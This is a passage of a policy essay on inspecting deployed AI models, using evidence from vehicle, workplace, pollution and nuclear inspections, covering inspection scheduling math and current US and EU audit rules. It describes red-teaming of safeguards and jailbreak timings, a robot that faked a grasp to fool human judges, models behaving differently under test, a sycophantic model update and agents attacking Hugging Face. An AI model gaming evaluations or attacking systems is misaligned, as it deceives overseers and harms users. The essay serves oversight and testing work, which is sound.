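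To deal with that problem, the study also used each state's past rates of speeding and drunk driving to predict whether it would have inspections. This method implies that inspections cut deaths by about a third, which is more than ten times the share of crashes with a recorded defect. The method is valid only if past speeding and drunk driving affect later deaths solely through inspections. But according to the study, they also lead states to lower speed limits and increase policing, which would save lives even without inspections.

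The studies reach different conclusions, but they are all consistent with a benefit of one or two per cent, which neither the Norwegian experiment nor the New Jersey comparison could have detected. The main limit on inspections is that most crashes are not caused by the parts that inspectors check, and the same limit would apply to AI. Confirming that a companion app had an up-to-date jailbreak filter would not have helped Lena, because her app harmed her by agreeing with her.

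Checklists also go out of date. GAO found that some American states did not know whether or how to inspect newer equipment such as tyre-pressure monitors. Some states left it out and others set their own pass marks, because the federal road safety agency had no regular way of giving them guidance.

### Workplaces that became safer

American workplace inspections have a better record. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency randomly chose workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The study found no sign that inspections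 lowered sales, reduced employment or made businesses more likely to close.

In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that the fall in injuries lasted at least five years. He estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000, including indirect costs such as lost production. The study could not show whether employers improved because they had to fix violations, because the inspector taught them something, or because the visit made them think about safety. It also covered only firms with a single site and at least 10 employees.

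The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims because employers' own injury logs can be misleading. Inspectors often order firms to keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise after a visit even as the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. A regulator that starts inspecting AI developers should expect reported incidents to rise in the same way, so it needs a measure of harm that the developers do not control.

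Federal inspections had a smaller measured effect. From 2001 to 2010, OSHA used a lottery to choose among workplaces with unusually high injury rates. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises a preregistered analysis of 13,251 of these workplaces. Serious injuries, those that kept someone off work, fell by 3% at the chosen workplaces, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). OSHA visited only about 80% of the chosen workplaces, so the estimated effect of a visit was a 4% reduction, or 0.8 fewer injuries over four years. In the following three years, OSHA also visited 24% of the workplaces that the lottery had passed over, which makes the difference between the groups smaller than the true effect.

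*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, a later paper by the same team (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), gives a larger estimate of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, a fall of 9%. An inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent roughly $4,250 per injury prevented on the cautious estimate and $1,400 on the later one. Even the higher figure looks like good value, though it leaves out what employers spent on the improvements.

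Johnson and colleagues also calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where machine learning predicted the largest benefit. Visiting those with the highest expected number of injuries would have done nearly as well. An AI regulator could start with a similarly simple rule and inspect the systems whose failures would hurt the most people. It would be sensible to choose some systems at random too, because without OSHA's and California's lotteries nobody could have measured whether their inspections worked.

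The lotteries are especially useful for judging certification schemes. OSHA runs a voluntary programme for safe employers, and its members have injury rates far below the average for their industries. Levine points out that a firm must have a below-average rate to join and stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, which have no effect. Some will have a couple of lucky years, and only those firms can become members, so the programme will appear to have made them safer. Certified AI developers could likewise have better records than others only because developers with bad records cannot get a certificate.

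### Auditors who report what the client wants

Governments that lack inspectors often require firms to hire private auditors. Ball's proposal for private certifiers of AI developers has the same structure, and the best evidence on how this arrangement can go wrong comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to pay an auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

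Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on 473 plants. About half stayed under the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit (about $900) in the first year.
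- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically within about 10 days.
- In the second year they tied auditors' pay to accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants kept particles in boiler smoke within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors had placed 73% of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Reporting a figure just inside the limit made a plant compliant on paper without making it look suspiciously clean.

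Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. So the old arrangement caused the false reporting, rather than a shortage of honest auditors. The reform did not end false reporting, though. Auditors still reported 39% of the particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the engineers.

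The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for readings far above the standard. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. Honest reports would probably have had much less effect if the regulator had never acted on them.

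Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they cannot tell which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If the plant can choose its auditor, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient, however often someone checks the readings. If nobody checks them, a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose. An auditor whose fee does not cover the tests has a strong reason to make up the results.

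Any regulator could have seen from the low price of audits that they might be inadequate. Plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. An AI regulator could make the same comparison. If testing a model against current attacks costs $80,000 in staff time and computing, a certifier that charges $30,000 is probably not doing all the tests.

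Car inspections create the opposite temptation, to exaggerate faults. Licensed private garages carry out the inspections in every American state that has them except Delaware, and a garage that also does repairs earns more when it finds a fault. GAO reported that officials in 11 of 15 states had difficulty overseeing inspections. A firm that both tests AI systems and sells filters would have the same reason to exaggerate. So someone other than the developer or the testing firm should ideally choose the tester, and the tester should not profit from the repair.

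### A bridge with years of bad reports

An accurate inspection report is not enough if the owner can ignore it. On 28 January 2022 the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed with a city bus and several cars on it, injuring several people but killing nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, concluded that corrosion had destroyed part of one of the bridge's steel legs. The steel was a kind that forms a protective layer of rust if it can dry out, but clogged drains had kept the legs wet and dirty.

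Inspectors had rated the bridge "poor" since 2011, and their reports repeatedly recommended maintenance that the city did not carry out. Some of this work, such as clearing drains, would have cost very little compared with replacing the bridge. The investigators also criticised the inspections and found that the calculations behind the bridge's 26-ton weight limit overstated its strength. But more inspections of the same kind would mostly have repeated the same recommendations.

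The city both owned the bridge and decided whether to pay for the repair, and it faced no automatic consequence for failing to act. Mullin and Hansen similarly found that officials who knew about failing water pipes still hesitated to replace them. A developer with many test reports could also leave known defects unrepaired, so a regulator should count the defects that firms have repaired as well as those that inspectors have found.

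### How often to inspect

The best interval between inspections depends on how much an inspection costs, how often a system fails, and how much harm a failure does while it lasts. Suppose the system fails λ times a year on average, and each failure does h dollars of harm a year until someone repairs it. Inspections take place every T years, and each one costs c and has a probability p of both finding an existing failure and getting it repaired.

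Inspections cost c/T a year. A failure can happen at any point between two inspections, so on average it waits T/2 for the next one. If that inspection does not lead to a repair, the failure lasts for another T, and so on. It takes 1/p inspections on average to get a repair, so the average failure lasts

T/2 + (1/p − 1)T = T(1/p − 1/2).

The yearly cost of inspections and harm together is therefore

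c/T + λhT(1/p − 1/2).

A longer interval makes the first term smaller and the second larger. Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the interval with the lowest total cost:

T = √( c / (λh(1/p − 1/2)) ).

The table shows the best inspection interval for different values of p when a system fails once a year, a failure does harm at a rate of $10 million a year, and an inspection costs $50,000.

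| Chance that an inspection leads to a repair | Best interval | How long a failure lasts on average | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37 days | 18 days | $1.0 million |
| 50% | 21 days | 32 days | $1.73 million |
| 25% | 14 days | 48 days | $2.65 million |
| 5% | 6 days | 114 days | $6.24 million |

The formula gives a shorter interval between inspections when they are less reliable, but the total cost still rises. Improving the inspection is usually a better investment than inspecting more often. If a $50,000 inspection works half the time, it would be worth paying up to $150,000 for one that always works. The last row is closest to Fern Hollow, where the recommendations led to almost no repairs. A regulator in that position would waste money by visiting every six days and should instead change what happens after the visit.

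The regulator will have to guess λ and h, but the square root makes moderate errors tolerable. If it guesses the harm at four times the true value, it will inspect twice as often as it should, and the total cost will be only 25% above the minimum. Large errors add more. If the system in the example had one perfect inspection a year, the total cost would be about $5 million a year, five times the minimum.

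The formula assumes that each inspection has a fresh chance of finding the failure. That is reasonable when inspectors sample different records each time, but not when they repeat the same test. If the test cannot detect half of all failures, repeating it ten times will still miss them, and they will last until a user or a journalist finds them.

The formula also leaves out deterrence. A firm that expects a visit may take more care, which lowers λ. Levine notes that his study could not measure how the threat of inspection affected workplaces that inspectors did not visit. Each inspection also takes up the time of the firm's own engineers, so c should include that time as well as the regulator's costs.

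### Fixed dates and surprise visits

A firm that knows the date of an inspection can prepare for it. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, which allowed a plant to switch on its pollution equipment for the day. A developer could likewise tighten its filters for a week and relax them afterwards, since strict filters annoy customers.

However, unpredictable inspections take longer on average to reach a failure than equally frequent inspections on a fixed schedule. If an inspector comes exactly every 30 days, the next visit comes an average of 15 days after a failure. If visits come at completely unpredictable times that average 30 days apart, the average delay is 30 days, because a failure is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. In the formula, the average duration rises from T(1/p − 1/2) to T/p. With perfect inspections, the lowest yearly cost in the example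 rises from $1.0 million to about $1.41 million, which is still less than the $1.73 million for a fixed schedule that lets the firm hide half of its failures.

A regulator can keep most of the surprise of fully random inspections, with a much shorter wait, by choosing a random day within each 30-day period. The average wait for the next inspection is then 17.5 days. After an early visit, the firm knows it won't be inspected again until the next period, so the regulator could add an occasional extra visit. This would be impractical for cars, which owners have to bring in, but it could be easy for a hosted model, because a tester can send prompts at any time, as long as the developer cannot tell them from ordinary traffic.

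### Inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors permanently at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Each site normally has at least two resident inspectors. They can walk through the plant without an escort, attend its meetings and read its fault records. Specialists from regional offices join them for particular examinations. Residents can also watch how an operator carries out duties that leave it some discretion, such as those under the Maintenance Rule.

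A resident inspector can notice a problem the day it starts, and sees how people work when they aren't expecting a visitor. If a resident costs $250,000 a year, two would cost $500,000, the same as the ten $50,000 visits required by the best schedule in the first row of the table. If the residents got each failure repaired within five days, the harm would fall from about $500,000 a year to $137,000.

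But resident inspectors aren't worth the money where failures do little damage. If harm in the example ran at $100,000 a year instead of $10 million, one perfect inspection a year would be best, and inspections and harm together would cost $100,000. Two residents would cost five times as much. Resident inspectors would therefore suit a handful of developers whose models are used in thousands of products, and visits or remote tests would suit nearly everyone else.

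Resident inspectors may also come to see the plant as its staff do. The NRC tries to prevent this by normally moving them to another site within seven years. Plant owners pay for most of the agency's work through fees, but the money goes to the agency, which chooses and employs the inspectors, much like the central pool in Gujarat.

Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the pressure. The corrosion had grown for years while resident inspectors worked there. Congress's auditors concluded in 2004 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections had given it incomplete and inaccurate information about the plant.

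The agency had also wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002. An inspector who works at a site every day may know better than a visitor what a shutdown would cost, so the power to extend a deadline might belong with someone who does not work there.

### A deadline for the repair

The formula assumes that a repair either happens at the inspection, with probability p, or waits for the next one. In practice repairs take time, and more frequent inspections cannot remove the harm that occurs between discovery and repair. If repairs take d years after discovery, the yearly cost rises by λhd. In the example, a 30-day delay adds about $820,000 a year, more than the $730,000 added when the chance of a repair falls from 100% to 50%. A one-year delay would add $10 million a year. Pittsburgh delayed its repairs for more than ten years.

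A missed repair deadline should have an automatic consequence, so that no one needs the courage to impose it. In Pennsylvania, a car that fails a safety inspection cannot get a certificate until it is repaired, and more than 529,000 vehicles there needed repairs to pass in 2014. If a rule had lowered the Fern Hollow Bridge's weight limit each time the city missed a deadline, and eventually closed the bridge, drivers would have noticed the neglect long before the collapse. They had not complained to the city about the rusting steel under the road, but they might have complained about the restrictions.

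For AI, the equivalent is to restrict the system while the developer works on the repair. Suppose an inspector finds that an assistant that ranks job applicants is rejecting qualified people by email. The developer can disconnect the email tool the same afternoon, so that a person checks every rejection, and then take a month to correct the ranking. If the rules set only a strict deadline for the full repair, the developer might rush the update. OpenAI's GPT-4o became sycophantic after an update that was released without the right tests.

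The time allowed for a repair should depend on the harm the fault does. At $10 million of harm a year, each day of delay costs about $27,000, which would justify an immediate restriction. At $10,000 a year, a day costs about $27, and the repair can wait for the next regular update. Only the regulator should be able to extend the deadline, and it should publish its reasons, because unlimited private extensions would amount to having no deadline.

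## Inspecting a deployed AI model

An inspector of a released AI model has to find out whether it is still as safe as its developer claimed and what the developer must fix. Suppose a regulator gives a team two weeks to inspect a hosted model that several hundred products use, including one that ranks job applicants. The team confirms which model is running, repeats the developer's safety tests, tries to break the safeguards, reads logs and incident files, checks whether the developer fixed the problems found last year, and writes a report with deadlines for repairs. Each step requires more access than an ordinary customer has, and each can produce a reassuring result even if the model is unsafe.

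### Confirming which model is running

The team first asks for the developer's release record, which should give the exact version of the model, the hash of its weights, the system prompt, the filters and the connected tools. It then picks a server that answers customers and has an engineer compute the hash there. If the hashes match, nobody has swapped or compressed the documented weights. The team has to compare the system prompt and filters separately, because a model with the right weights can still run without the filter described in the safety report. Abraham and Bucknall found that safety reports usually don't name an exact version. If this one doesn't, that is the team's first finding, and the later tests have no firm baseline.

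A developer could prepare one server specially for the visit, so the team also buys ordinary accounts under names the developer won't recognise. It sends the same prompts through those accounts, through a few deployers' products and through other companies' clouds. It should test at both busy and quiet hours, since some services send requests to a cheaper model when demand is high. The comparison has to be statistical because answers will not match word for word, even from the same model. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and small differences between computers can change an answer even with the randomness turned off.

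### Detecting a change from outside

The same statistics let people without special access notice that a hosted model has changed. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, compares many answers to the same prompts from a commercial service and from a reference copy of the model. If answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two sources are probably running different models. Of the 31 services tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave measurably different answers from the weights Meta had published. The method needs a reference copy, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. An inspector can get one for a closed model by having the developer run the documented version under supervision.

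An outsider without a reference copy can still test each month whether a model has changed. Suppose the job-applicant model refused a borderline request 20% of the time in February and 30% in March. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten with 100 answers from each month, and about one time in a thousand with 400. At a cent an answer, sending 50 borderline prompts 400 times each costs $200 a month, so a regulator could monitor dozens of models this way and visit the developers whose models had changed without notice.

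A change in a deployed model's test results calls for further investigation, because it may not reflect a change in ability. In 2023, researchers from Stanford and Berkeley reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. All 500 numbers in their test were prime. When the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested composite numbers, they found that the March version called nearly every number prime and the June version called nearly every number composite. The model's usual answer had changed, but neither version could tell primes from composites.

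### Rerunning the safety tests

Next the team reruns the tests from the developer's safety report, using the version of the model that customers use. It needs the prompts, the settings, the program that scored the answers and enough free use of the model to run everything several times. It also needs to know whether the published scores came from the model alone or from the model with its filters. If the scoring program is an AI model, the developer must supply the version it originally used, or a change in the scorer will look like a change in the model being tested.

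Small test sets make it hard to tell a real change from chance. Suppose the report records 5 harmful answers to 500 prompts, and the rerun produces 9. If nothing had changed, the rerun would still be at least that much worse about one time in five. With 5,000 prompts and the same rates, the counts would be 50 and 90, and chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference.

The newer version may score well only because the developer trained it on the test questions or very similar ones, so the team should add fresh questions of the same kind and see whether it still scores as well. The team also has to write new tests for any tool the developer has connected since the report, such as one that sends email.

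### Attacking the safeguards

To carry out the attack, the team needs accounts that the developer's abuse monitors will not ban, and legal protection for producing dangerous material in secure conditions. It also needs a copy of the model with the filters switched off, so that it can tell whether the model or a filter stopped a request. Telling the team how the filters work is also reasonable, because real attackers have months to work it out and the team has days. But at least one tester should use an ordinary account with the monitors running, because banning abusive accounts is itself a safeguard.

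The best figures on how long such attacks take come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The institute's experts took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests) for the first model's biological safeguards, and more than seven hours to find one for the second's. The institute had still found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In April 2026 it reported that its experts had needed six hours to find one for the safeguards meant to stop criminals using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for hacking.

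These times come from different models and kinds of misuse, so they don't form a trend. But they show that one skilled team can defeat a strong safeguard within a working day. An inspector who certified a filter a month ago therefore can't vouch for it now.

A failed attack is also weak evidence. Suppose a safeguard takes an average of 70 hours to defeat, and the chance of success is the same in every hour. A team that spends 40 hours attacking it has a 56% chance of finding nothing. If a hundred criminals each spend 40 hours, at least one will almost certainly succeed and can pass the method on. The inspection report should therefore give the hours spent and the access the team had, because "no jailbreak found" means much less after two hours than after two hundred.

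Inspections also need to be more frequent if attackers quickly find new ways past the filter. In the earlier example of a system that failed once a year, the best interval between perfect inspections was 37 days. If attackers found a new way past the filter every month, it would be less than 11 days. The full inspection takes two weeks, which is too long to repeat that often. A regulator could instead test the safeguards remotely every week or two, partly with automated attacks, and use site visits to check records that change more slowly.

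### Reading logs and incident files

To see what happened when real people used the model, the team needs conversation records, user complaints, alerts from the developer's monitors, and internal messages about how to handle them.

A random sample of logs is a poor way to find rare failures. If a serious failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one, even though a service with 5 million conversations a day would produce 500 such failures daily. The team is more likely to find failures if it samples the kinds of conversations where harm is likely. In the invented case of Lena, the companion model confirmed false suspicions in 10 of every 1,000 long conversations, so a sample of 300 long conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one case. The team should also read some conversations that raised no alert, or it will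 only learn about failures that the developer's monitors already catch.

A developer's incident files can be incomplete even when nobody has hidden anything, because deployers often don't pass complaints on. If the inspection team collects 40 complaints directly from deployers and finds only 10 of them in the developer's files, the developer probably doesn't know about most of what goes wrong.

Privacy limits log review more than any other step. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so inspectors should read logs on the developer's premises, with names removed where possible. Some business customers pay for a service that keeps no logs, and inspectors have to ask those customers for their own records. The rules must require the developer to keep other logs at least until the next inspection, or it could delete them before inspectors see them.

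Reading at this scale is expensive. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the work used about $400,000 of OpenAI model credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An investigator who relies on free credits could lose them by displeasing the company, and a model might miss faults that it shares with related models. A regulator with its own budget could at least check a sample of the conclusions with another developer's model.

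### Checking old findings and writing the report

Under last year's report, the developer had 30 days to stop hidden white text in a CV from moving an applicant up the ranking. The developer recorded that it met this deadline. To check, the team needs the exact steps that produced the original fault and a list of every version that customers can still choose. It tries the original text, then 30 rewordings, some in other languages or inside images, because a fix that blocks only the original text is not enough. The team repeats the test on pinned versions and on other companies' clouds, where the old fault may remain, and checks the change log for later updates that could have undone the fix.

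An inspector may be unable to confirm a fix even when the developer cooperates. After the UK institute defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them several times. But the version it then gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute could not check whether the final safeguards worked. In a formal inspection, the finding should stay open until the inspector has tested the version that customers get.

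The inspection report has to let someone who wasn't there repeat the work, so it lists the version, the dates, the hours spent on each step and any access the developer refused. It should also give an expiry date for the attack results. Each finding needs a severity rating, a deadline for the repair, a date for the retest and, if the danger is urgent, a temporary restriction. For example, the developer might have seven days to filter the new forms of hidden text on every version, and 60 days to set up a way for deployers to pass on complaints.

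The developer should see a draft of the inspection report so that it can correct factual mistakes, and the report should list every change made at the developer's request. Publishing a working jailbreak would help criminals, so the regulator should keep a full version and publish one that leaves out the method but still describes the harm and the deadline for fixing the problem. The regulator should decide what to remove, because the developer would be tempted to remove whatever embarrasses it.

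The first step is easy for an open-weight model because anyone can compute the hash of a downloaded file. But the developer has no logs from private copies, so the team has to read the records of the companies that host the model. The team should also attack a copy that has been trained not to refuse requests.

### Whether testing a finished model shows how it will behave

Some researchers doubt that this kind of inspection can work for advanced AI. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, Korzekwa (2023) criticises proposals under which a developer builds a system and puts it into use if it passes an evaluator's tests. He argues that a system's behaviour in tests is not a reliable guide to its behaviour in use. One of his examples is a simulated robot that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object, but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that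 it only appeared to grasp it. More tests of the same kind would not have revealed this to the people judging the robot. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

This argument is strongest against a single test before release. An inspector of a released model can also read what it did for real users. Logs from companion apps would contain Lena's conversations whether or not any tester had thought to imitate her. But this evidence exists only after somebody has been harmed or nearly harmed, and logs don't help with an event that has never happened, such as a model helping to build a weapon.

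A failed test proves that a fault exists, even though a pass may mean little. The inspector of the job-applicant model can therefore order the developer to fix the hidden-text fault without showing that the model is safe in general.

Inspectors can also examine how the developer works, as well as what its model does. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for outside experts to use at several points in a system's life, from the decision to build it through to monitoring. The experts interview everyone involved, including users and the people the system affects, study the data and test results, and rate each stage against a table of good practice. An interviewer might learn that nobody at the developer has read the complaints since the person responsible left, which prompting the model would not reveal.

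Kim and colleagues tried their approach on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about it. They regard the results as early evidence and don't claim to have shown that a better process causes better outcomes. Neither tool resembles a general chatbot with millions of users. A firm can also have good paperwork while running a dangerous plant, as the formally compliant operator of Fukushima did.

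Inspectors can rely less on predicting a model's behavior if they check limits that hold whatever the model does. For example, if the program that pays refunds rejects anything above $100 without a clerk's approval, an inspector can test that program like any other software. The limit works equally well whether the model is mistaken, hijacked or well behaved only in tests. This approach suits assistants that move money or send email, but it doesn't help with companion apps, where the harm comes from the conversation itself.

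Korzekwa's other objection, that advanced AI can cause serious harm during development, before there is any product to inspect, is harder to meet. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test, and no inspection of released models would have prevented it. He accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be useful alongside others, and the inspection described here seems best used that way. It suits faults that show up in use and that a developer can repair.

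### Who inspects now

Legislators and companies have set up several kinds of outside inspection since 2024, but none requires the whole procedure. The table compares the European Union's AI Act, Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 813 and AB 1405, the White House accord of September 2026, and the evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let into their companies.

| Inspector | Covers models after release? | Who pays? | What follows a bad finding? |
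|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under Article 92 of the AI Act | Yes | Article 92 does not specify | The Commission can request a fix, a restriction, withdrawal or recall, and can impose fines |
| Auditor under Illinois SB 315, yearly from 2028 | Yes, but the audit covers the developer's procedures | The developer may pay | A published report; the state can seek penalties if the developer broke the law |
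| Verifier or auditor under California SB 813 and AB 1405 | It can, if a company asks for an audit | The audited company may pay | No required repair; the audit can be evidence in a lawsuit |
| External auditor under the White House accord | Yes | Presumably each company | The company's own staff and board should see to the repair |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on the agreement with each company | Depends on the agreement | The company decides |

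The European Commission has the strongest inspection powers. Under Article 92, in Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the developer's documents don't settle the question, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code, through the API or other technical means. A separate regulation on evaluations, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, took effect on 10 August 2026 and covers the selection of experts and the technical means of access. According to CMS, the draft regulation also mentioned access to the weights and to the computers that run the model, which an inspector would need to compute a hash on a live server.

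If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a Union-wide risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to reduce it. A developer that fails to give access or carry out a requested measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A flaw that injures a few users might not meet the threshold for such an evaluation, though the Commission could still examine whether the developer had met its other duties.

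Article 92 allows evaluations but sets no timetable for them, so a model could never be evaluated. The Commission first has to learn of a problem. Its scientific panel can alert it, and a company that builds on a model can lodge a complaint against the developer, as the Cologne firm that made Lena's app could have done. The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and started by sending developers formal requests for information later that month, some of them about outside evaluations and monitoring after release, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the Commission also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

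The AI Office oversees general-purpose models and the systems that the same company builds on them, while national authorities oversee most other systems. If one company makes the model and another makes the job-applicant assistant built on it, the AI Office and a national authority could both need to inspect a single fault.

Illinois has the opposite arrangement, with a fixed timetable and little power to compel repairs. Its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the only state law of its kind to require an independent audit, unlike similar laws in California and New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. From 2028, each must hire an auditor every year. The developer and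 auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has written, published and followed its own safety framework. The Act doesn't require the auditor to send the model any prompts. If the framework commits the developer to monthly attacks on the safeguards, the auditor can check that they took place, but a developer that commits to less gives the auditor less to check. The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It wouldn't cover Lena's illness or a biased ranking of job applicants.

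The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, but the developer may require the auditor to read material on site and forbid notes or copies. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act does not require the developer to follow the report's recommendations. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.

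The Act addresses harm that can occur before release better than most inspection rules do. The framework must cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so an auditor could ask how the company contains agents it is still testing.

California has chosen to build up a supply of qualified inspectors before requiring anyone to use them. Under SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for recognising "independent verification organizations". The criteria concern systems "in operation", which clearly includes released models. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations. Those that do can pay market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is relevant but not conclusive. A developer could show a jury a favourable audit,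 and the injured person could answer that the auditor had tested a different version or had spent only two hours on the filters. This rule avoids the main weakness of Ball's proposal to grant certified developers immunity.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with California's AI rules from 2029, according to the official digest on CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove an offender from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Earlier drafts would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor could write a lenient report and apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

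MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" and expects more rules to follow California's. If they do, rulemakers can use California's register instead of each inventing a test of competence.

The White House accord relies on companies to check themselves. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor its models "during training and deployment" and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will assess the same controls,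 and a committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure the company deals with any problems.

The accord covers released models, and by involving the board it makes it harder for managers to hide a bad report. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. One company could commission two weeks of attacks and another a document review, and both would have kept their promise. The accord has no legal penalty, though its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps" into law later.

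Embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised, would bring inspectors closest to the daily work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to this in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. Like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants, such evaluators could notice a problem the day it starts. They could also see models not yet released to the public, which partly answers Korzekwa's second objection. Unlike resident inspectors, they have no government agency backing them, so a company that disliked their findings could end the arrangement. Unless the agreement lets them publish, outsiders might never learn why.

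A legislature could combine the better parts of these schemes and add little that is new. It could keep Illinois's yearly audit and independence rules, have the state choose the auditor and collect the fee, and give the auditor the same technical access as the Commission. The audit would include attacks on the version that customers use, with shorter remote tests during the year. The most important addition would be a duty to fix each serious finding in every version still in service by the date in the report, with a retest before the auditor closes it.

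## Reporting failures, ordering fixes and withdrawing a system

Inspectors will miss some failures, and others will happen between their visits. Someone then has to notice the failure, tell a regulator, repair or withdraw the system, and check that the remedy worked. American regulators have overseen this process for cars and medical devices for decades, while the equivalent rules for AI are new and mostly untested.

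### When Europe's reporting duties start

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must monitor it for failures and report serious incidents. Article 72 requires post-market monitoring throughout the system's life, which must cover its interactions with other AI systems where relevant. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authority of the country where they happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly causes a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. A recruitment tool that discriminates could fall into the last category. The European Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European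 Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

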